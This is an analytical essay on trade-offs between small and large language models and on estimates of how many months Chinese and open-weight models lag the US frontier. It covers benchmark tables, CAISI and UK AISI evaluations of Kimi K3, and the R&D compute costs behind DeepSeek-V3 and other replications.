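Small models also have trouble with long texts. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.4 mini and nano* gives results from a test in which a model must pick the right one of eight similar passages. In texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 86.0 percent and GPT-5.4 mini scored 47.7 percent. In texts up to twice as long, they scored 79.3 and 33.6 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* says that mini approaches GPT-5.4's success rate on programming tests and runs much faster, and one customer found it better than GPT-5.4 at completing tasks and citing sources. But an agent that works for hours builds up a long record of what it has read and done, so mini's weakness with long texts could matter more to a programmer than a few points on a mathematics test.

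### Sending only hard questions to the large model

A cascade gives every question to a small model first and passes it to a large one only if the small model's answer seems inadequate. Suppose that a query costs 1 on the small model and 20 on the large one, and that 80 percent of queries stop at the small model. The average cost is

1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5,

a quarter of the cost of using the large model every time. A router tries to save slightly more by choosing a model before either has answered. In this example its average cost would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, but it would have to judge how hard a question is without seeing an attempt at it.

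The saving depends on the difference in price. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano*, lists prices per million output tokens of $15.00 for GPT-5.4, $4.50 for mini and $1.25 for nano, the smallest version. If every model writes answers of the same length, a cascade that stops 80 percent of queries gives:

| Small and large model | Large model's price relative to small | Saving compared with always using the large model | Share of queries that must stop early to save anything |
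|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20 | 75% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | 12 | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 50% | 30% |

Nano saves more than mini only if it can handle nearly as many of the queries. A cascade also needs some way to recognise a bad answer. For code it can run tests, but for a legal opinion it may have to rely on the small model's own confidence. If 80 percent of queries stop at the small model and one in ten of those answers is wrong, at least 8 percent of all answers will be wrong, however good the large model is.

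For a developer with few chips, a cascade is mainly a way to serve more customers. In the worked example, the same chips could handle four times as many queries. But the cascade can't solve anything that the large model can't, so it doesn't help a follower without a frontier model reach the frontier.

Several models that answer together could, in principle, do better than any one of them. If three models are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80 percent of the time. Models trained on much the same web pages, and sometimes on each other's answers, are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

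Feng and colleagues' medical study also tested models as a panel of judges. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude the same pairs of answers that the physicians had compared, and measured how closely each model's ranking of the four systems matched the physicians', on a scale from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order). Gemini scored 0.47 and Claude 0.27. GPT-5.5 scored −0.20, partly because it strongly favoured its own answers. The three together scored −0.07, worse than Gemini or Claude alone. Rankings of only four systems are a crude measure, and most of the judges agreed with the physicians about which system was best. But any group of models that proposes several answers needs a way to choose between them, and adding a biased judge can make the choice worse.

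Another way to combine models is to train one general model, then split it into copies and train each further on a different kind of text. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) found that, with models of 2.7 billion parameters, 64 of these specialists performed best, but it recommends 16 as a compromise because maintaining 64 models and sending each question to the right one is expensive. Together, the 64 models have 173 billion parameters, so the collection as a whole is not small.

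### Letting a small model try again

A developer can also use more compute on each answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would find a solution 40 percent of the time in 10 attempts, 81 percent in 32 and 99.4 percent in 100.

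Real results improve more slowly because the model cannot solve some problems at all. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance per attempt on each of half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate on one attempt is still 5 percent, but 32 attempts solve only 48 percent of the problems, and no number of attempts will solve more than half.

The formula also assumes that something can recognise the correct solution. A proof checker or a thorough set of software tests can do this. With an imperfect checker, extra attempts soon stop improving accuracy. If a model is right 1 percent of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer. But if the model gives the right answer 30 percent of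 the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more attempts will make the most common answer more likely to be wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested a method that combines checking with voting. VibeThinker-3B writes 32 solutions to each problem, picks out five important claims from each solution, and tries to disprove them. A solution's weight in the final vote is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with one disproved claim counts about a third as much as a solution with none.

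| Test | One attempt | 32 attempts with checking | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 49% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 95.4 | 57% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 76.4 | 80.6 | 18% |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 72.9 | 9% |

The method removed about half of the errors in two of the mathematics competitions and hardly any in science. Answering again does not give a model a fact it lacks, and without that fact the model is also poorly equipped to detect that its own claim is false.

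Repeated attempts can also use up the compute that a small model saves. If all the answers are equally long, 32 attempts by a 3-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as one attempt by a model with 96 billion active parameters, even before counting the compute used to check the answers. DeepSeek-V3 has only 37 billion active parameters. The small model needs much less memory, so it can run on a cheap chip, but it might not need less arithmetic.

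Large models benefit from extra computation too. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* recalls that a method called Medprompt helped a general model to match or beat specialised medical models. It chose relevant examples to show the model, had it reason step by step, and asked the same question several times with the answer options in a different order. OpenAI now sells this kind of extra effort as a setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's scores on the firm's index at five levels:

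| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 |

Going from low to high effort adds 12 points but takes about two and a half times as long. Going from high to maximum effort adds only 2 points for a similar increase in time. Time is only a rough measure of compute, but the pattern suggests that extra effort stops being a good substitute for a better model fairly soon.

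Further training can improve a model beyond what repeated attempts achieve. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at problems it could already solve in several tries, in which case a company could skip the training and run the model more times instead. Cursor's researchers checked for this in Composer 2 and found that training improved both the average attempt and the best of several attempts, so the model was solving problems it had previously failed even with repeated tries.

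### What still needs the largest model

The largest models have the clearest advantage on work that draws on many fields, requires keeping track of very long texts or has no easy test of success. Planning the strategy for a difficult legal case has all three features. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the head of applied research at Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, as saying that the new general model was much better than its predecessor at complex legal tasks. OpenAI chose the quotation to promote its product, but it shows that a specialised company may prefer to build on someone else's general model.

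The successful substitutes still needed large models at some stage. VibeThinker learned from stronger models, and Composer 2 began as a trillion-parameter model. The Nvidia paper suggests collecting a large model's outputs to train the small ones that will replace it. A cascade still uses a large model for the hardest questions. The exception is a specialist model, such as MedGemma on retina photographs, which can learn things from labelled hospital data that a much larger general model hasn't learned.

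A company doesn't have to train the large model itself, though. Cursor used Moonshot's, and it can start again from a newer one when general models overtake Composer. So specialisation is a good strategy for a company with little compute, as long as somebody keeps releasing strong open-weight models. Cursor's researchers still see many cases where Composer 2 should be more intelligent or coherent, and they expect more training to help.

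For a country, relying on someone else's model is a bigger risk. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that some middle powers use smaller, distilled models, but only as part of a strategy of aligning with the United States or China and working with developers such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. Japan uses American frontier models while also investing in Japanese-language models for its government.

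## How far behind are the followers?

A follower's lag can mean the time since the leader reached the follower's present level (the backward-looking lag) or the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level (the forward-looking lag). In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on several tests. OpenAI had released o1-preview the previous September, so *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts R1's backward-looking lag on those tests at 4.3 months.

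A lag counted forward from a leading model's release can't be known until a follower catches up. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, and by Epoch AI's measure no Chinese model had surpassed it by December. In Epoch AI's updated scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is slightly ahead of o3 (148.2 against 147.3). Kimi K2.5 came out at the end of January 2026, more than nine months after o3.

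Nearly all published lags measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, because how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level can only be forecast. But a bank that wants to know when hackers will be able to download a model as good as today's best needs that forecast. The two lags are equal only if leader and follower keep improving at the same steady rate.

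### Measuring general ability

Tests go out of date quickly, and few models have taken all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which SCSP used to track the American lead, gets round this by putting many tests on one scale. According to the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the method gives each model a single level of ability, a, and each test a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. A model's expected score on a test is

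1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d))).

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the test's slope is steep, a slightly better model scores much higher. Epoch AI finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare models scored on different tests.

Epoch AI measured China's lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and finding the last date on which the best American model was no better. It counted a difference of up to one point as a tie. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025.

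In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) made a similar estimate for open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. They found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's previous estimate. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring the central estimate of the open model's score to be higher would raise the lag to six months.

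The stricter figure fits the scores better. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, 8 points take almost seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives lags longer than four months for particular skills, with about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and six to seven months for hacking.

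### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing centre. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had seen, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's scale works much like the ECI but gives every test question the same slope. These are some of the results, in percent:

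| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

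Overall, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time.

In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro did badly on PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used. Neither is public, so developers can't easily train for them.

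CAISI's choice of tests is open to criticism, although it committed to the list before seeing any results. It weighted five fields equally, but V4 Pro took only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning, so those two tests and PortBench, on which it was furthest behind, made up about half of its result. A customer who mostly asks science questions would notice a much smaller lag. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers American export controls and so has an interest in whether they appear to work.

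A reader of the LessWrong analysis pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores don't match the official ones. For example, CAISI gave Opus 4.6 63 percent, while the official figure is about 69. This barely affects the estimate of V4 Pro's lag, because CAISI averages the scores differently and its figure for GPT-5.5 was also about 6 points below the official one.

The choice of tests matters more when comparing one evaluation with the next. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That gap is two months smaller than in the spring, but this may not mean China has gained ground. CAISI left out abstract reasoning this time, and GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than V4 Pro on PortBench (41.7 against 43.8).

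Others measured GLM-5.2 as well. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2's lag depends on who measured it:

| Measurement | American model of similar ability | Lag in months |
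|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6–2 |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |

UK AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the followers had narrowed the gap in hacking. It says it probably underestimated open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

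All these national figures also understate how far behind any one company usually is, because "China's lag" is the lag of whichever Chinese company released a model most recently. CAISI considered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model in November 2025, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro had replaced it by April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was ahead by June.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in a comparison by the testing firm Arena. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind the same two models.

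K3 ranked on the index between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Fable 5, which was 37 days older, so scaling01 calculated a backward-looking lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk thought K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

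A week after the announcement, the British and American testing institutes published a very different result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers two hacking tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards taking control of the program. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

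| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws used to take full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The evaluation was small because the institutes had to host K3 in a way that limited which tests they could run. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the last column reflects those models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do.

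The gap between 32 and 76 is large, but American models had only just pulled ahead. In CAISI's tests for the GLM-5.2 report, Claude Opus 4.8, from May, scored 38 percent on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5, from April, scored 41. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in those tests and 24 in the joint evaluation, so the setups differed slightly. Even so, K3 was probably only a little behind GPT-5.5, which was less than three months older. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), interprets the joint evaluation as showing a lag of about six months.

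The lag could be longer in future. UK AISI cautions that we can't tell from open models' recent progress whether they will repeat the sudden improvement in hacking that came with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

scaling01 used early results to estimate K3's ECI, a measure of general ability, at 155.5. That falls between the scores of two OpenAI models from February and March, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and gives a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. K3 was particularly weak on FrontierMath, where it did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Projecting the Chinese trend, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it. The margin of error on that lag runs from just under 9 months to more than 14.

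### Why K3's results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests cover. Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 tests, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or long texts. Agent tasks and short coding problems also made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. If Moonshot concentrated on those skills, K3 could be close to the frontier in them and well behind in mathematics and hacking, even if every score was reported correctly.

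Developers can also tune their models to public tests by training on similar tasks and keeping whichever version scores best. Like leaked questions, this raises a model's score more than it improves its performance on new problems. Such tuning may be one reason DeepSeek's distilled student model did so much worse on the following year's AIME.

The LessWrong analysis is the best evidence that this affects the lag. It covers 17 tests, nine public and eight private. For each test, it set a series of thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each one and the first open model doing so. By mid-2026 open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both lags had been shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

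Tuning may not explain all of the difference. All three reasoning tests in the analysis are private, so part of the difference may arise because open models are weaker at reasoning. To avoid sending their questions to the developer, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of FrontierMath's material. These problems would make the lag on private tests look too long. But the analysis suggests that the lag on real work is probably longer still, because even private tests usually consist of the kind of neat, checkable tasks that developers train on.

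The Decoder suggests another reason for K3's poor hacking results. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the US government alleges, those answers would have included very few good examples of hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. This is plausible, but Moonshot may also just have put little effort into teaching K3 to hack.

Measuring the gap in percent adds to the confusion. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. A percentage gives little indication of how far behind the followers are in time, and it shrinks when the leaders approach the maximum score. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro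 scored 6 percent lower than GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science and 44 percent lower on PortBench.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the position in December 2026

In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further post-training. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index with 55 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. K3 had 44 points on the same version of the index. (K3.1 Pro's score of 46, mentioned earlier, is from version 5, which has different tests.) The improvement was very uneven:

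| Artificial Analysis test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long tasks on a computer's command line) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |

Moonshot made these gains in three months without pre-training a new model, so K3's weakness in security had more to do with its post-training than with its size or compute. Nobody has published an ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro that would settle this, however. Post-training did much less for science. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 38 percent on a test of scientific computing, while GPT-6 Astra scored 68 percent.

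K3.1 Pro also did poorly on sudo L7, a less familiar coding test with 60 tasks that checks whether an agent makes the decisions a senior engineer would, such as recognising when code that works is still the wrong code to release. According to Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, K3.1 Pro scored 16.7 percent, GPT-6 Astra 31.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.6. However, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder both scored 16.1, even though they come from two of the richest companies in the world. Surge sells training data to AI developers, and some of the models may have trained on similar tasks.

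There is no careful measurement of the overall lag from December or later. Wang estimated six to nine months in November, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned at the end of that month of up to nine. American companies have released stronger models since K3.1 Pro, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for general ability, and it agrees with most of the private tests. The lag is probably a few months at most on everyday coding and office work, which the public tests cover best.

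### Turning a compute gap into months

The earlier estimates of how long a tenfold compute gap should last rest on a simple formula. Suppose that the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and that the leader's effective compute grows g-fold every year. The follower now has as much as the leader had T years ago, where g^T = R. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln R / ln g.

With g = 13.5 and R = 10, the lag is 2.30 / 2.60 = 0.88 years, or about 11 months. If growth slowed to fourfold a year, the lag would eventually grow to 20 months, even though the ratio between the two developers' compute hadn't changed.

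If physical compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency grew 2.7-fold, Ho and colleagues' central estimate in 2024, the combined growth would be 13.5-fold a year. For more recent rates, the fourfold growth in Anthropic's spending on compute is a rough guide to growth in physical compute, and it can be combined with either 2.7-fold or the newer estimate of 6-fold for efficiency. The table also includes Parrack's gap of 3.5 to 1 between two leading companies.

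| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lag for a gap of 3.5 to 1 | Lag for a gap of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 11 months | 20 months |
| 10.8-fold (4 × 2.7) | 6 months | 12 months |
| 13.5-fold (5 × 2.7) | 6 months | 11 months |
| 24-fold (4 × 6) | 5 months | 9 months |

The formula can also convert a lag into a compute gap. At the three faster rates, Epoch AI's average lag of seven months corresponds to an effective compute gap of between 4 to 1 and 6 to 1. If the physical gap is tenfold, followers must be making up part of it in some other way, and distillation could account for the difference. Alternatively, the best Chinese developers may have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, as Parrack's estimate implies.

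All this assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, that both sides have equally efficient methods, and that growth is steady. The last assumption is wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The formula also leaves out the time a follower needs to study a new model and train its own.

The two kinds of lag differ when leader and follower grow at different rates. The backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader grew in the past, and the forward-looking lag on how fast the follower will grow. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year but a shortage of chips holds the follower to fourfold. If the gap is now tenfold, the backward-looking lag is 11 months, but the follower will need 20 months to reach the leader's present level. A year later the gap will be 34-fold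 and the backward-looking lag 16 months. Most of the harm from a chip shortage can therefore occur before the published lags show it.

### Models that the public has not seen

Public measurements use release dates, but a company can use a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it for selected organisations on 7 April and released Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score, to the public in June. Someone going only by Anthropic's publicly available models would have dated this level of ability three and a half months too late. Edwards and Emberson warn that, for this reason, their estimate of the lag is probably too short.

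Followers also have finished models that they haven't released, so the real lag differs from the public lag only by the difference in waiting times. If the leader waits three months before releasing a model and the follower waits one, a public lag of seven months means a real lag of nine. scaling01 thinks that American companies' longer safety testing might add about a month to the lag.

An unreleased model that is far better than the follower's doesn't affect the backward-looking lag. Mythos Preview, for example, didn't change K3's lag, because K3 wasn't close to matching it. Correcting K3's lag would require knowing when OpenAI's staff first had GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and outsiders don't know those dates.

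## What being first costs and earns

A leader has perhaps six to nine months to sell a new capability before a follower offers something similar. It has to earn back the costs that a follower could avoid, either in that time or from customers who stay afterwards.

### How much of the budget goes on searching

Developers can't tell in advance which designs, data and settings will work, so they try many of them before committing to a final training run. In a small example from Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates (the setting that controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters) for one stage of post-training, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, choosing the learning rate for that stage cost about $74,000.

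*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, has the best figures for whole companies. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. To estimate the cost of each final run, Denain and Wu divided the run's FLOP by the chips' probable speed, then multiplied the resulting hours of chip time by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

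| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

A follower that could skip everything except the final training run would need only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D budget, which would cancel out a tenfold compute gap. Neither Chinese company comes close to that. For each dollar of final training, OpenAI spends $10.40 in total, Z.ai $8.10 and MiniMax $4.40. If following is the reason for the difference, it cuts that total by a factor of 1.3 at Z.ai and 2.4 at MiniMax.

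It may not be, because MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, the same as Z.ai's. That figure is too low, since Denain and Wu couldn't remove the research behind Hailuo from the total, but the drop shows how little we can conclude from three companies. The figures also measure spending rather than computation, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

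The absolute amounts suggest a larger saving. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final runs, 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. Companies that spent so little on this research and still stayed within a year of the frontier must have learned a lot from others. But OpenAI also spent 15 to 18 times as much as they did on final runs, and got better models.

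### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In January 2025 many people took the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3 as proof that a frontier model could be cheap. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculates it as follows:

| Stage | Chip-hours (Nvidia H800) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
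| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hour figure is plausible. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that it implies the chips ran at about 23 percent of their peak speed, which is ordinary. The $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price, and Denain and Wu's range of prices would put the cost of the run at $4.2–8.4 million.

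DeepSeek says the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, and DeepSeek never rented the chips at that price. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 20,000 advanced Nvidia chips. It puts their servers at $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, which draws on the same research, reports that latent attention alone took months of work and a lot of chip time, and that some DeepSeek researchers earn over $1.3 million.

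Comparing $1.6 billion with $5.6 million is just as misleading, though, because the servers last for years and High-Flyer also uses them for trading. V3 took only about 1.6 percent of the chip-hours that 20,000 chips provide in a year. If the final run made up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's analysis, the compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. That is a rough guess at what people usually want to know when they quote the $5.6 million.

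American models look cheap by the same measure. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss 120B. At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, less than DeepSeek-V3 cost, though running OpenAI costs far more. Amodei's essay, reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, puts the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek therefore trained V3 for several times less than Anthropic spent on a comparable model. Some people wrongly concluded that it cost a thousandth as much because they compared one training run with a whole company's budget.

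The $294,000 quoted for DeepSeek-R1 is easy to misread in the same way. It leaves out the cost of V3 and of trials on a 30-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that these trials gave the team the confidence to go ahead with the large model.

### Three replications

Cases in which one group set out to match another's result show more directly what a follower saves.

| Original | Follower | Delay | Follower's final run | Result |
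|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months | A seventh of the cost | About as good |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | RoseTTAFold (University of Washington) | About 7 months | About half the compute | 80 points against 90 for accuracy |
| o1 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 months | Perhaps a tenth of the compute | Equal on several tests |

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million for GPT-3 and Meta $1.7 million for OPT-175B.

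Most of that saving came from waiting, which let Meta use a newer generation of Nvidia chips, up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. With experiments and failed runs included, Cottier's estimates rise to $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta. That means OpenAI spent about $3.10 on trial and error for every dollar of final training, and Meta about $2.50. The margins of error are wide, but having a published description of the model apparently didn't spare Meta much of the work of getting it to train.

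Smaller groups found it much harder to copy GPT-3. Cottier was 85 percent confident that only companies with over $10 million, or their partners, had built anything like it in the two years after it came out. Money could partly replace skill. With $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have copied GPT-3. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough, because they could have afforded more mistakes.

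In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind described its general design at the conference but didn't publish the details until July 2021. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021), which described another program for the task, came out the same day.

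When Baek and colleagues built RoseTTAFold, they knew of five features of AlphaFold 2, including its use of attention and DeepMind's training of the whole system together. They tried different combinations of these features and many ways of connecting the parts, then added their own third part of the network, which worked on the protein's three-dimensional coordinates throughout. Epoch AI's readings from a chart put RoseTTAFold's average accuracy at 80.3 and AlphaFold 2's at 90.2, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Baek and colleagues suspected that RoseTTAFold was less accurate because their chips had too little memory for larger models. But it was much faster to use, taking about ten minutes on a gaming card for most proteins, while DeepMind had reported using several chips for days.

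This was a remarkable result for a university, but not a typical one. The same laboratory had come second in the contest with its previous method.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was unusually easy for competitors to reproduce. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes its gains to a new way of training, without a large increase in compute. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning, but competitors could still see that the approach worked. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced it in only about two weeks.

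If DeepSeek had trained R1 on o1's reasoning, R1 would be a case of distillation, not rediscovery. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one researcher said DeepSeek's denial was as convincing as any publication could make it, though another couldn't completely rule out the copying.

When R1 appeared, OpenAI was already moving on to o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that o3 came out only four months after the full version of o1 and used ten times the training compute, which probably refers to compute for reasoning. DeepSeek copied the idea behind o1 in four months, but Chinese developers needed more than nine months to pass o3.

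### Why it helps to know that something works

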